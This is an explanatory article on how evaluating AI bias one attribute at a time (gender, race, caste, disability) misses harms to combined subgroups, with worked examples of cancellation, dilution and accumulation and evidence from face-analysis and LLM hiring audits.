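# Why single-axis safety evaluations miss harms at the intersections of identities

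## What single-axis evaluation and intersectional harm are

A safety evaluation measures the harm that an AI system does, or might do, to individuals, groups or society. Developers and researchers mostly test for harm to groups one attribute at a time, comparing results by gender, then by race, then perhaps by age. This is called single-axis evaluation. It doesn't measure results for people with a particular combination of attributes, such as disabled Dalit women (Dalits are at the bottom of the South Asian caste hierarchy), so a model can pass every check and still harm them.

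A table in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) lists the "net bias" in several language models' decisions, in percentage points, for fifteen combinations of gender and race (it treats Muslims as a race). For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the White average is +0.1, weighting men, women and non-binary people equally, and the non-binary average across the five races is +2.8. A tester who saw only those averages would have little to report, but the figure for White non-binary people is +10.2. Negative figures for White men (−4.0) and White women (−5.9) offset this in the White average. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, also has a small White average (+0.4), but its figure for White non-binary people is −11.7, in the opposite direction from Claude's. The table gives no margins of error, and with fifteen figures per model, a few large values will occur by chance. It is better evidence that averages can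 hide subgroup differences than that either model has a settled prejudice.

### Terms and measures

An attribute is one recorded characteristic of a person, such as gender, race, age, caste or disability. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) defines a subgroup as the overlap of groups that are each defined by a single attribute value. For example, the subgroup of Black women over 60 is everyone who is Black, female and over 60. A marginal result is the result for one attribute value, averaged over all other attributes, like the +0.1 for White people above. A disaggregated evaluation reports results for each subgroup separately.

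The harm rate is the share of a model's outputs for a group that count as harmful or wrong under a stated rule. If 6 of 200 answers to deaf users contain dangerous medical advice, the harm rate for deaf users is 3%. The rate depends heavily on the rule, and four measures are common in this field. Suppose a filter meant to remove hateful posts screens 200 posts by Black women, 20 of which are actually hateful. It removes 30 posts, 12 hateful and 18 harmless.

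- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the decision in question. Here it is 30 out of 200, or 15%.
- The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the system marks as positive. The filter removes 18 of the 180 harmless posts, or 10%.
- The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that the system misses. It leaves up 8 of the 20 hateful posts, or 40%.
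- Calibration concerns predicted probabilities: among cases given probability p, a share p should turn out positive. Of every 100 posts that the filter rates 30% likely to be hateful, about 30 should be.

Which of these counts as harm depends on who is affected. Wrongly removing a post silences the woman who wrote it, while leaving a hateful post up hurts whoever it targets. The selection rate is the only one of the four measures that a tester can compute without knowing the right answers, which makes it convenient but rather crude.

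### From General Motors to face analysis

The idea comes from employment law. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) examined three American discrimination cases brought by Black women. In one of them, *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women argued that the company's seniority system perpetuated earlier discrimination. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964. During a later recession it laid workers off by seniority, and every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. The district court granted summary judgment to the company. It would not let the women sue specifically as Black women, rather than on behalf of women or of Black people.

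Treated as a measurement procedure, the court's position is a single-axis evaluation. An employer could pass both of the permitted tests without ever hiring a Black woman, because white women would count toward the total for women and Black men would count toward the total for Black workers.

The first well-known measurement of this kind in AI came almost thirty years later, and by now it is history too. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial services that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Existing face datasets held few darker-skinned women, so they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist supplied the final skin-type labels on a six-point scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru split into lighter and darker halves. The error rates, in per cent,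 were these:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

(Buolamwini and Gebru label the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are right. Their group sizes and other columns fit together only if it is simply the share of each group's faces that the service got wrong.)

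A single-axis audit would have found that all three services made more errors on women than on men, and more on darker faces than on lighter ones. But it would have given a wrong picture of how large the problem was and whom it affected. Face++'s error rate for darker faces was 16.5%, which is far from the rate for either darker men (0.7%) or darker women (34.5%).

Poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained some of this, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were of consistently good quality. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker women in these portraits and none of the men or lighter women. Buolamwini and Gebru allowed that skin colour might be a proxy for facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

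### Disadvantages that add up, and disadvantages that do not

When someone has two disadvantaged attributes, the harms from each may add up, or the combination may cause a harm that neither attribute causes alone. Crenshaw made the second, stronger claim when she wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

Kanubala and Valera write the difference as a formula. For two yes-or-no attributes, with r as the rate of the outcome,

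interaction = r(both) − r(first only) − r(second only) + r(neither).

In the Face++ example, the first attribute is darker skin and the second is being a woman. If the two effects had simply added up, the error rate for darker-skinned women would have been 0.7 + 6.0 − 0.8 = 5.9%. It was 34.5%, so the interaction is 28.6 percentage points. The same calculation gives 15.9 points for IBM and 13.1 for Microsoft.

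Kanubala and Valera use this formula to classify discrimination. They call it "multiple" when both attributes have an effect but the interaction is zero, and "compounded" when both marginal effects and the interaction are nonzero, as in the face-analysis results. They reserve "intersectional" for cases where both marginal effects are zero and only the interaction is nonzero. These cases are the worst for single-axis evaluation because every marginal comparison shows no difference.

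Some audits call their findings intersectional without having measured an interaction. A common criterion reports a combination of attributes whenever it fares worse than each attribute alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is too easy to satisfy, because separate effects can meet the criterion just by adding up. If a model rates women three points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and Muslims four points higher on depression, and the two effects add without interacting, a Muslim woman is five points from the Hindu man (3² + 4² = 5²), farther than either attribute alone would put her. On 150 artificial datasets that contained no interactions, the criterion with its usual significance test flagged 66.1 of 738 subgroups on average.

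Rahul and colleagues then had 13 open language models answer questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian personas. The common criterion, this time with a stricter significance test, flagged 7.1% of subgroups as intersectional, while a comparison with the additive prediction flagged 3.0%. Much of what such audits report may therefore be two separate biases added together. Among the few effects that remained, the combination of gender identity and sexual orientation was the strongest in every model. An interaction between caste and class appeared in 12 of the 13 models, but only in a counterfactual test, which changes only the identity cue in the input and compares the outputs. The study measures which traits models attribute to people, not harm, and the direction of the effects changed with the wording of the prompt.

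Kanubala and Valera simulated loan decisions with known sources of bias and found that existing "intersectional fairness" metrics were more sensitive to additive bias than to bias from interactions between identities.

The distinction between additive harms and interactions hardly matters to a person refused a loan, who faces the same seven-point disadvantage whether or not it is the sum of three and four. It matters to whoever has to find or fix the problem. An additive harm can be predicted from good results for each attribute and repaired one attribute at a time, while an interaction can be found only by measuring the combination. Whether a harm counts as an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose a harm has a base rate of 1%, each of two attributes alone doubles it, and people with both face a rate of 4%. That rate is one point higher than addition predicts, but exactly what multiplication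 predicts. In the broad sense, intersectional harm covers any raised harm rate in an intersectional subgroup, whether or not an interaction causes it. Scholars dispute how much of Crenshaw's idea a difference between rates can capture, and Rahul and colleagues call theirs a working definition.

### Three places where identity enters

Face analysis involves only the person in the photograph, but a generative model involves at least three kinds of people, and identity can matter for each.

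The identities at issue may belong to the person the model describes or judges, such as the applicant in a CV, the patient in a case note or the character in a story. The personas in the Indian study belong to this group. They may also belong to the person using the model, which may pick up their identity from a name, a dialect or something they mention in passing. Finally, they may belong to the raters who decide whether an output is offensive or dangerous. Developers use the raters' decisions as labels to train and test filters.

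A disabled Dalit woman could occupy any of these positions. A model might mark down her job application, or give her worse advice when she asks about her rights at work. A panel of raters that includes nobody like her might label a caste insult harmless. Good results in one position are weak evidence of good results in the others. A model that refuses to endorse a stereotype about deaf people may still misread a deaf user's written English.

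### What developers report

Developers publish their test results in system cards, which accompany a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, appeared on 1 September. Its chapter on bias and integrity covers political even-handedness, election integrity and one test of demographic bias, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). BBQ measures bias about the people described in its questions. In a typical item, two people aged 78 and 22 organise a book club, and the model has to identify which of them was forgetful. The ambiguous version gives too little information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds the missing facts.

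On BBQ, Mythos 5.1 answered 100% of the ambiguous questions and 89.9% of the disambiguated ones correctly. Its bias scores were 0.03% and −0.91% respectively, where zero means that errors lean neither towards stereotypes nor away from them. BBQ covers attributes including age, race, gender, disability and socioeconomic status, but Anthropic's card gives only overall figures, so it reports less on this test than a single-axis evaluation would.

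That omission matters more for some numbers than for others. If the model got every ambiguous question right, it got them right for every subgroup in the test. The 10.1% of disambiguated questions that it got wrong could be spread evenly across subgroups or concentrated in a few. A bias score near zero is even less reassuring, because it is a signed average. A lean towards stereotypes about one group can cancel a lean away from stereotypes about another, much as the White figures did for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

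BBQ can also test combinations of attributes. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it this way on six current models, and notes that most earlier studies with BBQ and similar benchmarks tested one attribute at a time.

OpenAI focuses more on the user. The bias chapter in its GPT-5.6 system card is less than a page long and contains one test, the First-Person Fairness Evaluation, which measures fairness towards the person typing rather than someone they ask about. In an August 2026 update to that model, OpenAI added its first dedicated evaluations for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, repeats them and divides the results by type of harm: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, emotional reliance, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. This is a serious single-axis evaluation, with its own standards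 for one group of users. Age is the only attribute it covers, so the score for eating disorders combines teenage girls and boys.

Independent testers have mostly categorized safety evaluations by something other than users' identities. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models in January. Its leaderboards separate text from images, ordinary prompts from deliberate attacks, and multilingual performance from compliance with regulations. It tested 18 languages, the closest it came to covering an attribute of the user. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier review by a Google DeepMind team, said that evaluators need to measure how harm differs between groups. But it sorted more than 200 evaluations by method, type of risk, context and medium, and did not record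 whether they reported results by group. The gaps it found were in medium, risk and context.

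## How a harm to a combined group disappears from single-attribute results

A single-attribute result is an average that weights each subgroup by its size. A high rate of harm in one subgroup can disappear from that average because low rates elsewhere offset it (cancellation) or because the subgroup is small (dilution). A single-axis evaluation can also miss a harm when several gaps, each small enough to pass, add up for people who have all the attributes (accumulation).

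### Cancellation

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagined a population that splits evenly by race and, independently, by gender. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) gives a positive label to black men and white women and to nobody else. These are the shares that get the positive label:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
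| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a classifier gives the positive label to all black men and white women and to no one else, black women never get it. Yet if the four groups are the same size, both races and both genders get the label half the time. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though they note that it can happen by accident. Comparing error rates by race or gender alone doesn't reveal the harm either. If half of all cases are truly positive, regardless of race and gender, the false positive rate is 50% for each race and each gender, even though it is 100% for black men and white women and 0% for everyone else.

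The same thing can happen with a safety measure. Suppose a chatbot serves equal numbers of people in four groups and gives dangerous answers at these rates:

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalit | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| Other castes | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| All | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Dalit women get dangerous answers nine times as often as Dalit men. A tester who only compares women with men, and Dalits with other castes, misses this difference because the rate of dangerous answers is 5% in each of those four groups.

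Exact cancellation requires an unusual pattern, though. With four groups of equal size, the single-attribute results can all match only if people with both attributes have the same harm rate as people with neither. Here, men of other castes would have to fare as badly as Dalit women, an unlikely result for a model that had absorbed common prejudices. Partial cancellation doesn't require such an unusual pattern. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) reports that in data from the NLSY, an American survey of young people, the disparity between races in a model's treatment was smaller among women than among men. A single figure for race, averaged over both sexes, would overstate the disparity among women and understate it among men.

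### Dilution

Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's users are over 60, 20% are disabled and 20% write in a second language, and that these attributes are independent. The chatbot harms 10% of the users who have all three attributes and 2% of everyone else.

| Users | Share of all users | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| With all three attributes | 0.8% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 99.2% | 2% |
| With one given attribute, whatever the others | 20% | 2.32% |
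| With two given attributes, whatever the third | 4% | 3.6% |

Of the users over 60, only 4% (20% of 20%) also have the other two attributes. The rate for users over 60 is therefore 0.04 × 10% + 0.96 × 2% = 2.32%. In general, the subgroup raises the single-attribute rate by its excess harm multiplied by its share of the people with that attribute, which here is 8 × 0.04 = 0.32 percentage points.

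Nothing offsets the harm in this example, and every single-attribute result correctly shows an increase, but an increase of 0.32 percentage points is easy to overlook. In a test with 10,000 users, about 46 of the 2,000 users over 60 would come to harm, compared with 40 at a 2% rate. Chance easily produces a difference of that size. Among the 80 users with all three attributes, about 8 would come to harm, compared with 1 or 2 at a 2% rate.

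Some measures of subgroup fairness give small groups less weight by design. Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. Users with all three attributes are 7.9 points above the overall average, but because they make up only 0.8% of the population, their gap counts as 0.06 points. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) acknowledge that this weighting makes the measure easier to estimate from a sample, but object that it permits very unfair treatment of tiny subgroups. They also doubt that a developer should have to guarantee fairness to every subgroup, however small. As a compromise, they keep the size of the gap separate from the size of the group, and report what share of people face a gap larger than a given size.

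### Accumulation

In the third mechanism, the gap for each attribute is small enough to pass, but the gaps add up for people with both attributes, so the harm is missed even without an averaging problem. Suppose a model harms 2% of people who are neither Dalit nor disabled, and each attribute adds 4 points. If the four groups are equal in size and the tester accepts gaps of up to 5 points, both single-attribute tests pass with a gap of 4 points. Yet the model harms 10% of disabled Dalit people, 8 points more than people with neither attribute.

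| | Disabled | Not disabled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalit | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Other castes | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| All | 8% | 4% | 6% |

The caste gap and the disability gap are 4 points each, so the model passes both checks, but disabled Dalits are 8 points above the base. A tester who compares each group with the overall average of 6%, as many do, sees gaps of only 2 points. The interaction is 10 − 6 − 6 + 2 = 0, so the tester could have found the problem by adding the two single-attribute gaps, but applied the tolerance only to each gap separately. With five such attributes, the worst-off subgroup would be 20 points above the base, and the model would still pass every check.

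Tolerances that use ratios have the same weakness. Under an American guideline that Kanubala and Valera describe, a decision process is potentially biased if a disadvantaged group gets favourable outcomes less than 80% as often as an advantaged group. If the ratio for each of three attributes is exactly at the 80% limit and their effects multiply, people with all three get favourable outcomes 51% as often as people with none (0.8³ = 0.512).

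### What marginal results can determine

The three examples differ in which parts of a subgroup's rate are at work. For two attributes, with values a and b, those parts are

r(a, b) = m + α(a) + β(b) + γ(a, b).

Here m is the overall mean. With equal groups and independent attributes, the main effect α(a) is the marginal result for a minus m, and β(b) is the same for the second attribute. The last term, γ(a, b), is the interaction term, whatever is left over. For Dalit women in the cancellation example, the four terms are 5 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 9%. For disabled Dalits in the accumulation example, they are 6 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 10%. (For people with both of two yes-or-no attributes, γ is a quarter of the interaction as the four-rate formula defines it, which is 16 points for Dalit women.)

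Marginal results determine m, α and β but not γ, because there are four unknown subgroup rates and the marginal results provide only three numbers. With ten yes-or-no attributes, there are 1,024 subgroup rates, and the marginal results provide only 11 numbers.

A tester who knows only the marginal results and the group sizes can still work out a range for a combined group's rate, because rates can't fall below zero. The rate for disabled Dalits in the accumulation example must be between 8% and 16%. For Dalit women in the cancellation example, the range is 0 to 10%. For users with all three attributes in the dilution example, it is 0 to 58%, so the marginal results barely narrow down the rate for the people who matter most there. Economists and political scientists have long dealt with versions of this problem. *Regressions, Short and Long* (Cross and Manski, 2000) studies what an analyst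 can learn about averages for joint groups when one data set records the outcome and another records the second attribute. Its leading example is working out how different groups voted from district totals and census figures.

If the two attributes do not interact, a subgroup's rate equals the sum of its two marginal rates minus the overall mean. For disabled Dalits, that is 8% + 8% − 6% = 10%. Single-axis checks are enough when the tester has good reason to rule out an interaction, has measured the main effects precisely, and assesses the predicted subgroup rates as well as the separate gaps.

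Medical researchers routinely assume that one treatment doesn't change the effect of another. In a factorial trial, patients receive treatment A, treatment B, both or neither. The researchers compare everyone who got A with everyone who did not, and do the same for B. Each patient counts towards both comparisons, which saves money. In *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, Walter and Belo (2023) cite a review of 44 such trials, 82% of which used the design mainly for this efficiency. They warn that even a small interaction between treatments can substantially bias the comparison, and that many of these trials are too small to detect one.

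Whether two attributes interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects, and so does the prediction for the combined group. In the accumulation example, the base rate is 2% and the rate for each attribute alone is 6%, so a tester would predict 10% for disabled Dalits if the effects add and 18% if they multiply. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* that when two factors both cause an outcome, the size of one factor's effect must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both.

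A prediction from marginal results can also look more accurate than it is, because the average for women already includes the women harmed by the interaction. For Face++ in *Gender Shades*, adding the error rates for darker faces and for women and subtracting the overall rate predicts 27.8% for darker women, fairly close to the actual 34.5%. But the same method predicts 7.2% for darker men, whose actual rate was 0.7%. That prediction is too high because the error rate for darker faces includes the errors on darker women.

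The evidence on how often marginal results are enough in practice is mixed, and it comes from conventional prediction models. In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns and the same co-authors trained models on four datasets to have similar false positive rates for each attribute separately. On three of the datasets, these models did much worse on subgroups than models trained with the subgroups in view. The exception was a dataset on law students and the bar exam, where fairness on each attribute was almost enough to produce subgroup fairness. That dataset had only four protected attributes, but the small number may not explain the result, since a dataset on income had three and showed a large gap. On every dataset except one about students' course results, reducing the single-attribute gaps also reduced the subgroup gaps, though by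 less. The researchers used their size-weighted measure and tested the models on their training data, so the results are weak evidence about small groups or new cases.

Molina and Loiseau got a more encouraging result with 1990 US census records. They trained a model to predict poverty and looked at sets of eight attributes. Combining the single-attribute gaps gave estimates that were, on average, reasonably close to the largest gap between any two subgroups. On artificial data with randomly generated rates, the same method would have given an estimate near zero, because the random differences averaged out in every single-attribute result.

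### Unequal groups and correlated attributes

Equal group sizes made cancellation look harder than it is. Suppose that two independent attributes each apply to 10% of users:

| Users | Share of all users | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | 1% | 41% |
| First attribute only | 9% | 1% |
| Second attribute only | 9% | 1% |
| Neither | 81% | 5.4% |

All four marginal results are 5%. Here, no other group has to fare as badly as people with both attributes, because slightly lower rates in two groups, each nine times as large, offset their higher rate. The smaller the subgroup, the worse the harm that can be offset this way.

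Correlation between attributes causes a different error. Even without an interaction, a marginal gap then mixes the effect of one attribute with the effects of others that tend to accompany it. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) illustrates this with a made-up university whose figures come from a study of kidney-stone treatments. Applicants of gender A are more likely to get in than applicants of gender B within each race, but less likely overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It works for harm rates too. Suppose that 90% of non-binary users are young, compared with half of other users:

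| | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary users | 4% | 12% | 4.8% |
| Other users | 2% | 10% | 6.0% |

Being non-binary adds 2 points at every age, but the marginal results suggest that the model treats non-binary users better than others. Because the interaction is zero, a tester who knew the size of each of the four groups could recover both effects from the marginal results. Without those counts, the simple prediction formula fails.

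Correlation can also make harm to a subgroup easier to see. Disability tends to be more common at older ages, so disabled people would make up a larger share of users over 60 than the dilution example assumes, and harm to them would change the marginal result more. Molina and Loiseau use dependence between attributes to decide which ones to measure jointly. Their method starts with single attributes and merges two at a time, as long as every resulting group has enough data. Each time, it chooses the merger that leaves the groupings closest to independent. In their census experiments, this improved on estimates from single attributes.

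### Why checking pairs is not enough

Testing every pair of attributes would catch the harm to Dalit women, but pairwise results can miss harms in the same ways single-attribute results do. For example, three yes-or-no attributes could define eight equal groups, with a harm rate of 9% for people who have one or all three of the attributes and 1% for people who have none or two. Splitting the results by any one or two attributes would then show a rate of 5% in every group. Once two attributes are fixed, the third determines whether a person's rate is 1% or 9%, and a pairwise check averages over the third. Dilution can also hide harms from pairwise checks. In the earlier example, the users harmed at a rate of 10% raise the pairwise rates only to 3.6%.

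A three-way interaction is the amount by which the interaction between two attributes differs between people who have a third attribute and people who don't. Katsoulis, Gomes and Bamia (2020), in *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*, looked for one in mortality among 15,903 Greek women, using obesity, smoking and low adherence to a Mediterranean diet as risk factors. For women with exactly two of the factors, mortality was lower than the sum of the separate effects would predict, by 0.23 to 0.30 times the mortality of women with none. For women with all three, it was higher than the sum would predict, by 1.20 times that baseline. An analyst who had seen only the pairs would have expected the three factors together to raise mortality by less than the sum of their separate effects. The estimates are based on 1,204 deaths and are imprecise, with a 95% interval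 around 1.20 that runs from −0.43 to 2.82.

Equal rates across all full combinations of attributes do guarantee equal rates for every single attribute and every smaller combination, since those rates are averages of the same number (*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, 2025). *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) proves a general version and shows that the converse fails. The guarantee assumes that every subgroup's gap counts in full. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) gives a counterexample in which gaps are weighted by subgroup size. It has eight yes-or-no attributes and one person in each of the 256 combinations, and an algorithm puts everyone with the first attribute in one cluster and everyone without it in another. No combination has a weighted gap above 1/256, but the gap for the first attribute is 1/2. A tester who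 weights by size therefore still needs the single-axis checks.

Measuring every full combination without weights would in principle close these gaps, but each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of subgroups. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) points out that group comparisons lose statistical power as the number of groups grows. Kearns and colleagues proved that even with unlimited data, finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case.

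## Evidence from hiring and medical decisions

Two yes-or-no attributes define only four subgroups, so a tester can measure each one directly. Studies of hiring often combine race with gender in this way, using a method that economists developed to detect discrimination by human employers.

### How a paired-résumé audit works

A paired-résumé audit is a counterfactual test in which the tester writes two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, one suggesting a Black applicant and the other a White applicant. An employer or a model judges each résumé. Because the schools, jobs and skills are identical, any consistent difference in the judgments must come from the names.

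Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such an audit on 14 language models. They made four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 real American entry-level vacancies, or 24,024 pairs in all, using names from earlier field experiments. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether to give the applicant a phone interview.

The racial gap is the share of White-named profiles that get a "yes" minus the share of Black-named profiles that do. Pairs in which both versions get the same answer cancel out. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, accepted only the White-named version in 953 pairs and only the Black-named version in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

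McNemar's test checks whether the pairs with different answers split more unevenly than expected by chance. The test statistic is (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443), or about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Four pairs shared each vacancy, so to calculate the confidence interval, Gao and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples of whole vacancies and recalculated the gap each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

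### A penalty for Black men

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, used random assignment instead of matched pairs. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing the work experience, education and skills at random from real résumés, and gave each one a random name that signalled race and gender. GPT-3.5 then scored every résumé from 0 to 100. These are the differences from the average score for White men, after statistical controls:

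| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 | +0.038 |
| White | 0 | +0.223 | +0.112 |
| Both | −0.152 | +0.301 | |

The model scored Black men 0.303 points below White men but Black women 0.156 points above White women. These differences largely cancel out in a race-only report, which would have shown that Black applicants scored 0.074 points lower than White applicants, a difference that is not significant at the 5% level. A gender-only report would have shown that women scored 0.452 points higher than men. Someone who read only these two reports would conclude that the model favoured women and that race had little effect on its scores.

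Adding the separate effects would not have revealed this either. Adding the bonus for White women and the penalty for Black men to the score for White men predicts a score of −0.080 for Black women, slightly below White men. Black women scored highest of the four groups, 0.459 points above that prediction. This interaction is larger than any of the separate effects.

These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a cut-off. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would qualify. Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to be hired than similar White men, while White women would be 1.4 points more likely and Black women 1.7 points more likely. Black men would still be hired about 91% as often as Black women, well within the American 80% guideline. Measuring all four subgroups reveals the penalty for Black men, but a tester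 who applied that guideline would still pass the model.

In 2025, An and colleagues published an expanded version of the study in *PNAS Nexus*, adding GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. The differences in hiring probability were about 1 to 3 percentage points. The researchers' VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models favoured women and most penalised Black men.

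Black men also fared worst in a simulation of résumé screening that used a different kind of model. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. They put 120 names on more than 500 résumés and compared them with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of tests and women's names in only 11.1%. In some comparisons between Black men and another group, the models favoured the other group in every test. These percentages are shares of tests, so they don't measure how much any applicant lost.

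An and colleagues found a preference for women, which conflicts with Wilson and Caliskan's results on gender. But both studies found a much larger difference between Black women and Black men than between White women and White men.

### Newer models, and four missing numbers

Gao and colleagues found that the racial gap changed direction after 2023. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. The gender results, which cover one model fewer, are similar: ten of the 12 newer models favoured women and two showed no significant gap. Some of the results, in percentage points, with positive numbers favouring White applicants or men and 95% intervals in brackets:

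| Model | Release | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 (1.71 to 2.13) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 (−1.18 to −0.52) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 (−2.41 to −1.82) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 (−0.14 to 0.35) |
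| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 (−0.91 to −0.43) |

The baseline in this comparison is a single model, GPT-3.5, and other audits disagree about its biases. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men, whereas An and colleagues found that it favoured women. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two more résumé audits of one version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias, and the other found neither. The direction of a gap evidently depends on the prompt, the names and the jobs as well as the model.

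Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* also supports the direction of the newer results. It describes an audit in which 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than White men. But a model that favors Black applicants in hiring can still reproduce racial stereotypes in other tasks. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on labeling texts, and 18 of them rated texts with Black-associated names as more aggressive.

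The main limitation of Gao and colleagues' study for intersectional harm is that they created profiles for all four combinations of race and gender but report no result for any of the four. Their gender gap pools Black and White applicants. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap on race or gender, so it passes both single-axis tests, but its results could still hide the pattern that An and colleagues found.

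The published counts limit how large a hidden difference could be. Across 24,024 gender pairs with Black names and 24,024 with White names, GPT-5.4-mini accepted only the man in 1,738 pairs and only the woman in 1,684. At the extreme, every pair that favoured the man could have had Black names and every pair that favoured the woman White names. The model would then favour men by 7.2 points among Black applicants and women by 7.0 points among White applicants, and the published gender gap would be the same. Nothing suggests a split this extreme, but the marginal results can't rule it out.

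The upper limit on the gender gap within each race is much lower for Google's Gemma-4-31B. It accepted only the man in 499 pairs and only the woman in 586, so the gap can't exceed 2.4 points among applicants of either race. When a tester publishes only marginal results, a low number of pairs with different answers is more reassuring than a small overall gap.

Publishing the four acceptance rates would settle the question without another experiment. The pooled gender gap for GPT-5.4-mini has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. The difference between its gender gaps for Black and White applicants would have a margin of about half a point, small enough to detect an interaction of one point. Readers can't safely infer the four rates from the separate race and gender results, because some models behaved differently in the two comparisons. GPT-oss-120b, for example, accepted 13% of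 applicants in the race comparison and 45% in the gender comparison, and Gao and colleagues don't explain why.

### When every subgroup average looks fair

Even a complete set of subgroup averages can miss some effects of a name. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied models that summarise résumés for someone else to judge. They varied the applicant's name across combinations of four racial or ethnic groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and two genders, and had four models write 982,656 summaries of otherwise identical résumés. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant suited the job. The factual sentences changed little with the name, but the assessments occasionally changed a lot, especially in the three open models.

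Nghiem and colleagues then had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, rate applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. The scores differed consistently by race when the models were given the résumés themselves. When the models were given only Gemma's one-sentence assessment of each applicant, the average differences between the eight groups disappeared or became negligible, so a tester who compared subgroup averages would have approved the assessments.

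Yet individual scores became less stable when the judge read only the assessment instead of the résumé. Nghiem and colleagues compared each résumé's scores under the eight names. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the share of résumés whose highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart rose from 5.4% to 14.0%. With Gemma, it rose from 8.1% to 20.6%. The researchers also calculated how often two names would lead to different decisions on the same résumé if applicants needed a score of 6. When the judges read only the assessments, an average of 8.8% of the 28 possible pairs of names got different decisions with GPT-4o-mini, and 10.2% did with Gemma.

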